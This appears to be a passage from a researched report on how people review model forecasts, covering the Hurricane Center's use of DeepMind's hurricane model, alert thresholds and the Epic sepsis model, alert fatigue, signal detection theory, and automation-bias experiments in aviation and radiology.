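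Another comparison measured intensity errors when rapid intensification occurred or was forecast. In the Atlantic, forecasters had smaller errors than the models at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, forecasters were among the best up to 36 hours. At longer lead times, some consensus and regional models did better, though there were few cases.

DeepMind's model may complement human forecasters. Local 10 reported that, among models that gave probabilities of rapid intensification in 2025, DeepMind's ensemble was the best two to three days ahead but struggled at short range. A center could rely on the model for early warning and on its own staff as the storm gets closer.

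In October 2025, while Hurricane Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane with winds of 80 mph, forecasters predicted that it would reach Category 5. They had never before made such a forecast for a hurricane that weak. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* attributes the decision largely to DeepMind's projections. The forecasters correctly trusted these over the GFS, which wrongly predicted that Melissa would turn away before reaching Jamaica.

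### Why forecasters avoid sudden changes

People who act on a hurricane forecast want it to be steady as well as accurate. Suppose a county needs two days to evacuate. The noon forecast puts the storm's track 100 miles to the west, the 6 p.m. forecast puts it directly over the county, and the midnight forecast puts it back to the west. An official who acted on each forecast would order an evacuation in the evening and cancel it overnight, after thousands of people had left, and those people may not leave the next time they are told to.

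Forecasters therefore tend to move gradually. If the models shift 100 miles east, forecasters might move the official track 50 miles and wait for the next cycle. This avoids two large changes if the models shift back, but if the shift was real, the official forecast stays 50 miles off for an extra six hours. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) describes the Hurricane Center as knowingly giving up some accuracy for consistency.

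Cangialosi and colleagues measured consistency by how much a forecast for about four and five days ahead changed from one cycle to the next. Over 2023–25, official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific changed less and had smaller errors than those of the American, European and British global models and the HCCA consensus model. Another consensus model was about as accurate as the forecasters in the Atlantic, and about as accurate or slightly more accurate in the eastern Pacific, but its forecasts changed more in both.

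This comparison included no AI model, and the evidence from individual storms is mixed. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track shifted much more than the official one, though its average error was lower. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, Local 10 reports. During Hurricane Isaias a month later, the physics-based models' forecasts kept changing instead. The center's director, Michael Brennan, told KSL that his staff relied on the AI models partly because they were more consistent.

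Keeping forecasts steady has another drawback besides lost accuracy. A forecaster who regularly moves only halfway towards the new evidence expects to move the published track again in the same direction. Users who have noticed the habit can predict the next revision, but others won't know that the forecast differs from the forecaster's best estimate. A reviewer who adjusts a flood probability to suit a road closure does something similar, but the center is open about the practice and many of its users want it.

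The practice used to do more harm to intensity forecasts. According to KSL, before the AI models arrived, the center tended to raise its predicted peak step by step as a storm strengthened, so the official forecast often lagged the storm's actual strength. Brennan said forecasters had been making bolder early predictions for several years, including for Helene and Milton in 2024, and credited better physics-based models as well as the newer AI ones.

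### The 2026 season

In August 2026, DeepMind's researchers published a paper on the model in *Nature*. Google lists its title as *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI*. They tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024, and Google DeepMind says its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An extra day would matter greatly to a county that needs two days to evacuate. But the comparison was with other models, so it doesn't measure the gain over an official forecast.

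Several people who score the Hurricane Center's forecasts, including Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin, co-wrote the paper, which gives them a stake in the model's reputation. But the scoring leaves them little room for favouritism, because it measures distances and wind speeds against the same best track for everyone.

In Franklin's preliminary figures for 2026, which Local 10 published in September, DeepMind's model was further ahead in forecasting storm tracks. Up to 6 September, its track forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. In forecasting intensity, it was about level with the forecasters, and HCCA did best. The 30% may not apply to the Atlantic, because most of the season's hurricanes had been in the Pacific, where the model had already been clearly ahead at long range in 2025.

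Isaias was the Atlantic's first hurricane of the year. From the first advisory, before the storm had a name, forecasters based their forecast closely on DeepMind's and said the storm would reach Category 2. Many physics-based models predicted a weaker storm on a different track. Isaias briefly reached Category 3 before coming ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 hurricane on the night of 9 October. It killed at least four people and cut power to more than 670,000 customers, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026).

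*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis by the weather company HurriLab. In that analysis, the American and European physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, while DeepMind's model, three days ahead, predicted the time to within a few hours. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, had led the introduction of AI models at the Hurricane Center and also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

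Whether review improved the track forecast for Isaias depends on which model the official forecast is compared with. The official track was much better than the GFS's, but the forecasters seem to have added little to the track from DeepMind's model, which they were following. They did improve on that model's intensity forecast. Infobae cites Brennan's estimate that the official intensity forecast was 20% to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's.

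### What is left for the forecaster

The Hurricane Center's staff argue that they are still needed to choose among models. Brown told The Straits Times that individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next, and that specialists decide which of them best represent a given storm. Even the best model forecasts some storms poorly. Infobae reports that DeepMind's model did poorly in predicting the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific in 2026, within weeks or months of its success with Isaias.

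Models of different kinds also make different mistakes. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, who has since left the National Hurricane Center, argued that comparing AI and physics-based models helps forecasters understand the range of possible outcomes. He also said that the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model. This was broadly true in the years before DeepMind's model, but it was no longer true of track forecasts in 2025.

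One defence of the forecasters is that nobody knew at the start of 2025 which model would turn out best. Norcross (2026), in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, recalls that DeepMind's model did well in tests on past storms before that season but gained credibility at the center only gradually. A cautious forecaster therefore had good reason to give it limited weight in July 2025. The defence is weaker for 2026, when forecasters had a full season's results and still, according to preliminary figures, issued tracks that were less accurate than DeepMind's. Some of that loss of accuracy may come from keeping forecasts consistent, but no one has published an estimate of how much.

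It is also hard to tell when a model like this is about to fail. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who once advised the center, told KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that meteorologists don't know why such models get a forecast right or wrong. Google DeepMind calls it an open research question how its model predicts intensity so well from such coarse data. Forecasters can still compare the model's output with the latest aircraft and satellite observations. But if the starting data look sound and the prediction still seems odd, they have little besides the model's past record to judge it by.

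Software can take over corrections from forecasters when a model's errors are regular. In 2025, the AI model of the European weather centre ECMWF predicted hurricane tracks very well but made the storms far too weak, so a forecaster who knew this could use its tracks and disregard its winds. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a simple correction that makes a version of the model competitive with the best operational intensity forecasts. A large language model, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the correction in a few hours under one scientist's direction. Local 10 notes that the correction doesn't yet cover the ensembles that forecasters rely on most, so they still have to allow for the weak winds themselves.

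Forecasters may also lose the advantage they get from choosing among models. HCCA already adjusts its weights according to past performance, and it was the leading intensity model in Franklin's figures for 2026. As the consensus models include DeepMind's predictions, forecasters will find it harder to beat them by knowing which model to trust, and will need information that none of the models use.

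Judging by the record on average track error, forecasters have little reason to depart far from DeepMind's model without specific evidence, such as an aircraft report that the storm has re-formed 40 miles from the model's starting position. They have more reason to revise its intensity forecasts, particularly for the first day or so and when a storm may be about to intensify rapidly.

Forecasters also do work that these averages don't measure. They make their own estimates, in steps of 10%, of the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical storm. In 2025 the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated in both oceans, while the seven-day ones were often too low. Forecasters also work out what hazards a storm's track could bring, which Brennan told KJZZ is what people really need to pay attention to. A small change in track can change which bay floods, and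 someone has to explain that to residents.

The center's staff also supply some of the training data for DeepMind's model, including the best tracks they draw up after each storm. Brennan told KSL that this was one reason the model forecast intensity better than earlier AI models did. Cutting the staff because the model had outperformed them could make later versions less accurate.

None of these figures measures harm directly. A 50-mile error counts the same in the open ocean as it does off Tampa, where it might determine whether a million people evacuate. The center has found that its track errors are smaller when US coastal warnings are in force, probably because aircraft are collecting more data. The same data also improve the models, so the center would have to compare its forecasts with DeepMind's, using only those made while warnings were in force, to find out whether review is effective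 when lives are at stake.

*WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a newer version of Google's model. In its disclaimer, Google calls the system experimental and tells users to defer to official alerts for the protection of life and property.

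## How alert thresholds decide what gets reviewed

The Hurricane Center's forecasters review the forecast for every storm. But a hospital model may score every patient every 15 minutes, producing far more scores than anyone could check, so reviewers usually see only the patients whose score reaches an alert threshold. For everyone else, the model has in effect forecast that nothing will happen, and nobody checks that forecast. Whoever sets the threshold determines how much work the reviewers have and which of the model's errors they can never correct.

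The action threshold, C/L, is the probability above which protective action is worth its cost. It makes sense to set the alert threshold lower, because having a reviewer look at a patient's chart costs much less than most treatments.

### From base rate to positive predictive value

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. It depends on how common deterioration is and on how well the model separates patients who will deteriorate from those who won't. The base rate, b, is the share of patients who will deteriorate. The model's sensitivity, s, is the share of these patients it flags, and its specificity, t, is the share of the other patients it leaves unflagged.

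Out of N patients, N × b will deteriorate, and the model flags N × b × s of them. The other N × (1 − b) will not, and the model wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × (1 − t) of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts, N cancels out:

positive predictive value = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − t)).

If a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate, it will flag 16 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980. Only 14% of these 114 alerts are true, and reviewing them all at five minutes each takes 9.5 hours. The other 4 patients who will deteriorate trigger no alert, so nobody reviews their forecasts.

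The positive predictive value is low mainly because deterioration is rare. The same model's alerts would be right 47% of the time on a ward where 10% of patients deteriorate, but only 4% of the time on a ward where 0.5% do. A hospital that extends a model from intensive care to its general wards can therefore expect a larger share of alerts there to be false, even if the model works equally well in both places.

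Reviewers who see only the alerts can remove false alarms, but they can't raise the sensitivity above the original 80%. If they wrongly dismiss a quarter of the true alerts, the hospital finds 12 of the 20 patients instead of 16, and its overall sensitivity falls to 60%.

### What changes when the threshold moves

Suppose the hospital could also choose a lower or a higher threshold for the same 1,000 patients, with these results:

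| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts | True alerts | Positive predictive value | Patients missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 70% | 313 | 19 | 6% | 1 | 26.1 hours |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 114 | 16 | 14% | 4 | 9.5 hours |
| High | 60% | 95% | 61 | 12 | 20% | 8 | 5.1 hours |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 199 alerts and finds 3 more patients, or one patient for every 66 extra alerts, which take about five and a half hours to review. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much early review helps those patients and on what the nurses would otherwise be doing. The low threshold isn't practical for a hospital with one reviewer on a ten-hour shift, because most of the 313 alerts would go unread.

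*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) measures the trade-off between false alerts and missed patients for a score that predicts whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. In past records from 21 hospitals, raising the threshold from 93 to 97 out of 100 increased the positive predictive value from 9.0% to 14.2% but cut the sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6%. The median warning time also fell from 16 hours to 5. A rising score reaches 93 before 97, so a higher threshold delays some alerts and removes others.

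A better model eases the trade-off between catching more cases and reviewing more false alerts. At its usual moderate-risk threshold, the older National Early Warning Score had almost the same sensitivity as eCARTv5 at a threshold of 93, but its positive predictive value was only 5.4%. Staff would have had to review about 19 alerts for each true one, compared with 11 for eCARTv5.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

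Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

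The model raised alerts in 6,971 of those hospitalisations, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. These figures overstate its usefulness, because clinicians had noticed many of the flagged patients themselves. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

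A common measure of sepsis prediction models is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 in independent studies of Epic's sepsis model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how sepsis was defined, as Epic had identified cases from billing codes.

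In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It performed better than the first version at every site. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

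Two other evaluations ran the second version silently, so its scores could not influence treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) studied a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) studied an unadjusted copy at Tufts Medicine, also near Boston.

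| Setting | Version | Sensitivity | Share of encounters flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (2021) | First | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Four health systems (2026) | Second, adjusted locally | 60% | about 5–19% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham (2026) | Second, trained locally | 82% | 21% | 11% |
| Tufts (2026) | Second, unadjusted | 62% | about 14% | 14.5% |

The rows can't be used to rank the hospitals, because they differ in patients, thresholds and definitions of sepsis. They do show that a better model needn't produce more trustworthy alerts. At Mass General Brigham's threshold, the better model caught many more patients, but the positive predictive value was about the same as in Michigan. No threshold at Mass General Brigham gave a positive predictive value above 50%. The value also depends on how sepsis is defined, and Dutta and colleagues found values of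 6.8% and 5.9% under two other standard definitions.

The 60% sensitivity in the four health systems leaves out some of the patients who fell ill fastest. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and if they are included as missed cases, the model's sensitivity there falls to about 42%. A missing score therefore doesn't tell a reviewer that the patient is at low risk.

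The table counts each encounter once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each prediction separately, they found about 24 false alerts for every true one. If each alert takes five minutes to review, that is about two hours of review for each correct alert. In the four health systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

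None of these evaluations measured whether the alerts saved lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study, in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the Epic model. They warn that the hospital may have started to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many alerts, most of them false, tend to respond more slowly or stop checking them properly. This alert fatigue is partly a reasonable response to experience. In the example of 1,000 patients, a reviewer who dismissed all 114 alerts unread would be right 86% of the time but would miss all 16 patients whose alerts were correct.

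Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated this in the four health systems and found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

An experiment on recorded scores at Tufts suggests that muting can also hide important alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues muted the model for eight hours after each alert, its average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. They suspect that early false alerts suppressed later, correct ones. If a nurse rightly dismisses an alert at 8 a.m. and the patient develops an infection at noon, the software cannot send another alert until 4 p.m. The experiment did not measure how tired clinicians become without muting.

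### Why people miss what is rare

People also miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching displays missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The effect also appears in specialists at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied mammogram reading, a detection task rather than a forecasting one. Over nine months they slipped 50 positive and 50 negative cases into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases as one set. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than when half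 the cases were positive.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (g = −1.80). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in how much evidence people demanded, so the pooled figure may overstate that shift. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices.

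Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. This complicates Kahneman and Klein's advice that experts need prompt feedback, because when targets are rare, people mostly receive confirmation that they were right to report nothing. Feedback summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but only one publication had tested them.

In most of the low-prevalence conditions, a target appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, which is close to the share of Epic alerts that are true when researchers count every prediction separately. Reading a chart is different from searching a picture, so the effect on hospital reviewers may be smaller or larger. If it does carry over, a low alert threshold not only adds hours of review but also makes reviewers miss a larger share of the true alerts. For example, if reviewers recognised 90% of the true alerts at the middle threshold in the earlier table but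 only 75% at the low one, where true alerts are rarer, they would find about 14 patients at either threshold, despite reviewing 199 more alerts at the low one.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute it to lapses of attention, but making people wait before they answer does not eliminate it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered 50 extra displays with known targets among 250 ordinary ones, and people found more of the real targets. Their later experiments suggest that the benefit is largely limited to targets that resemble the added ones.

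### Choosing which cases a person sees

A fixed threshold is the simplest way to select cases, and an auditor can easily check that staff followed it. Hospital groups such as Kaiser Permanente and Duke have separate teams that review the resulting alerts. But a fixed threshold selects the patients with the highest predicted risk, who aren't necessarily the ones whose care a review would change. If the model predicts a 90% risk for a patient and is nearly always right about such patients, a doctor should go to the bedside without waiting for a review.

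Another method is to review the cases the model is uncertain about. If doctors act at a probability of 10%, the hospital could have reviewers check patients between 5% and 20%, where a modest correction could change the decision. Patients above 20% would go straight to a doctor. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design by Boussina and colleagues, whose sepsis model labels doubtful cases indeterminate instead of raising an alert. This reduces false alarms, but someone still has to decide what to do about the indeterminate cases.

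A model's uncertainty doesn't show that a person would do better. Some patients are hard for everyone to judge, and sending them to a reviewer adds work without reducing errors. Under a third method, learning to defer, engineers train a rule on past cases to predict where review helps. For a case with features x, let m(x) be the expected harm from using the model's forecast, h(x) the expected harm after a person reviews it, and r the cost of the review. The system sends the case to a person when

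h(x) + r < m(x).

Suppose a wrong forecast counts as a loss of 100 units and a review as a loss of 1. For one patient, the model has a 10% chance of being wrong and the reviewer has a 15% chance. Review would raise the expected loss from 10 to 16, so the model's forecast should stand without review. For another patient, the model has a 5% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer who can talk to the family has only a 1% chance. Review would lower the expected loss from 5 to 2. Selecting cases by the model's uncertainty would wrongly prioritize the first patient for review over the second.

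Estimating h(x) is difficult. The hospital needs the model's forecast, the reviewer's judgement and the eventual outcome for the same cases, with enough cases of each kind to show where reviewers do better. If its reviewers have only ever seen patients above the alert threshold, it has no evidence of how they would judge the others. Deterioration is also rare, so 1,000 reviewed patients may include only 20 who deteriorate. The estimates go out of date when the hospital replaces the model or the reviewers change.

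Both of these methods fail when the model is confidently wrong. If a river gauge sticks at a low level, the model may give a 0.1% chance of flooding. Selection by uncertainty won't send that forecast for review. A deferral rule won't either, unless its training data included stuck gauges and its inputs reveal that this one has stuck. Otherwise, its estimate of m(x) is as wrong as the forecast. An organisation can catch some of these cases with simple rules that ignore the model's confidence, such as sending a reviewer every case with a missing blood count or a gauge reading that hasn't changed for six hours.

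### Checking cases that nobody flagged

Simple rules catch only the failures someone has thought of. To find the others, reviewers need to look at a random sample of cases the model did not flag. In the hospital example, the model did not flag 886 patients, 4 of whom will deteriorate. The hospital can work out the model's positive predictive value, 16 out of 114, from the alerts alone, but it can't tell from them whether the model missed 4 patients or 40.

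A hospital can later find some of the events its alerts missed, such as deaths, in its records. Missed sepsis is harder to find because it may go unrecorded if nobody suspects it. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so their figures don't include sepsis that nobody treated. They also acknowledge that alerts may have prompted some of those tests, inflating the model's accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version.

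Suppose 20 patients have sepsis and the model flags 16. Staff test all 16, but only 2 of the other 4. The records then contain 18 cases, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 89% instead of 80%.

The sample has to be random because staff who choose the cases themselves will tend to pick patients they are already worried about. They would overlook patients whom the model rates as low-risk and the nurses think are well, and those are the patients a hospital is least likely to find any other way.

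The sample of unflagged patients also has to be large. If reviewers check 300 and find no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, because zero events in n cases gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n. At that rate, about 9 of the 886 unflagged patients would be misses, and sensitivity would be only 64%. Checking 300 charts at five minutes each takes 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day for a month.

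A hospital can learn more from the same review hours by sampling more heavily where it expects misses, such as just below the threshold, and then weighting the results to represent all unflagged patients. It should mix the sampled charts, unlabelled, with the ordinary alerts, since a reviewer who knows that the model didn't flag a patient may look less carefully. The reviewers' judgements on these patients can also inform a deferral rule, adding evidence that alerts alone can't provide.

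## Why reviewers accept wrong forecasts and reject right ones

Even when the right cases reach them, reviewers accept some wrong forecasts and override some right ones, and a measure that reduces one mistake often increases the other. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, explains this tradeoff by distinguishing two properties of the reviewer. Sensitivity here means the reviewer's ability to tell wrong forecasts from right ones, although for alert models it means the share of cases the model flags. The criterion is how much evidence of a mistake the reviewer needs before overriding a forecast.

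### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that each forecast leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. On a scale of suspicion, right forecasts average 0 and wrong ones average d′, and both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer overrides whenever suspicion exceeds a level k. Then

catch rate = Φ(d′ − k) and false-override rate = Φ(−k),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Here d′ measures sensitivity, and k is the criterion. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 flood forecasts, of which 100 are wrong.

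| Reviewer | d′ | k | Wrong forecasts corrected | Right forecasts changed | Wrong forecasts after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1.5 | 31 | 60 | 129 |
| Urged to be more sceptical | 1 | 1.0 | 50 | 143 | 193 |
| Given the gauge readings | 2 | 1.5 | 69 | 60 | 91 |

Telling the reviewer to question the model more raises the catch rate from 31% to 50%, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at recognising mistakes. The reviewer wrongly overrides 83 more right forecasts while correcting 19 more wrong ones, and a manager may mistake the higher catch rate for improvement. Showing the reviewer the gauge readings raises sensitivity, so the catch rate more than doubles from 31% without any extra false overrides.

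More scepticism can still be the right policy. The 19 extra corrections are worth the 83 false overrides if an uncorrected error does more than about four times as much harm as a false override. Harm is lowest when

k = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′,

where R is the number of right forecasts times the harm of a false override, divided by the number of wrong forecasts times the harm of an uncorrected error. If both mistakes do equal harm, R is 9, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1 should override almost nothing, correcting four or five forecasts and spoiling three. With a d′ of 2, the best criterion corrects 46 and spoils 16. If an uncorrected error does ten times the harm, the less sensitive reviewer should override far more often, changing about a third of the right forecasts in order to correct 73 of the wrong ones.

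*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take advice from an AI. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, people do best with no general leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice. A leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is.

In-Mind examines how often doctors who are right about 80% of patients could spot the mistakes of a program that is right about 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 100 patients, only the program will be right in 18 cases and only the doctor in 8. A doctor who overrides the program at every disagreement will therefore make more mistakes than the program would. If the doctor and program tend to be wrong about the same patients, both numbers shrink, but the difference is still 10. To improve on the program, the doctor needs some way, beyond disagreeing with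 it, to recognise the cases where only the doctor is right.

A model's stated confidence can help reviewers decide which forecasts to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If a flood model is right 90% of the time but equally confident in every forecast, its confidence doesn't help the reviewer find the 10% that are wrong.

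Reviewers' overall accuracy can also stay the same while their criterion changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares an AI that recommends an answer with one that helps people weigh hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but the design affected how much evidence they required and which errors they made, even when they were experts in the subject.

### Automation bias and complacency

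Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a forecaster overlooks a rising river because no alert has sounded. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. For example, a forecaster might issue a flood warning because the model predicts a flood, even though a camera shows a calm river and the gauge is known to be faulty.

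Complacency is a related failure that depends on workload. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) uses the term for people who monitor a machine too little because other tasks compete for their attention. A forecaster taking calls from three counties may not look at the gauge for an hour. Automation bias can affect someone with plenty of time, who sees that the gauge reading contradicts the model's forecast and accepts the forecast anyway. Having a colleague take the calls would reduce complacency but might do nothing about automation bias.

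Automation complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both involve attention, since people who rely on a machine look less at the evidence that could contradict it. They found both problems in experts and novices.

### The simulated flight task

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999, though it tested monitoring rather than forecasting. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. During eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

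Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was really 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

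The aid still helped overall. Students who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. It prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about six, so it would have done more harm than good only if the errors it caused were nearly twice as serious as the ones it prevented.

However, the students' checking improved the result by less than one event in 100, even though the information they needed was on the same screen. The aid alone was right on 88 of the 100 events. The students corrected between five and six of its 12 mistakes but went wrong on five of the events it had got right.

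Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the experiment as a warning about modern cockpit design. Results from students with a few minutes of practice are weak evidence about airline crews, but Skitka reports that pilots also showed automation bias in a related simulator study.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that telling them they must verify the aid's instructions did not reliably reduce errors of omission or commission. Nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or adding a second crew member. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission. A general appeal for vigilance may therefore not even shift the criterion.

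### Clinicians given wrong advice

Most of the medical experiments concern diagnosis, where the answer already exists and the clinician could in principle find it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

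| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column applies the signal detection formulas to the averages for each group. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and changed about 20% of the right ones, so they were no more likely to depart from a suggestion when it was wrong. The calculation is rough and somewhat understates their ability to spot mistakes, because it counts a radiologist who spotted a mistake but chose another wrong category as having missed it. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

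These percentages probably overstate the problem in an ordinary clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists responded to advice they believed came from an AI. A clinic would also be unlikely to keep using a system for long if it was wrong about 30% of images. If mistakes were rarer, radiologists would face fewer of them but might be less likely to notice each one.

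A smaller experiment suggests that experience can give more protection than this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the most experienced could be due to chance.

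Having reviewers read the same scans without AI provides a baseline that simpler measures lack. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This includes mistakes the residents would have made without AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, included such a baseline in a much larger experiment. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and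 three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to also see explanations of the predictions, based on the X-rays.

Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3. If those effects held in a hospital, AI without explanations would make clinicians less accurate overall once more than about one in five predictions was biased in this way. The experiment didn't compare the clinicians with the model alone, so it can't show whether their review was effective.

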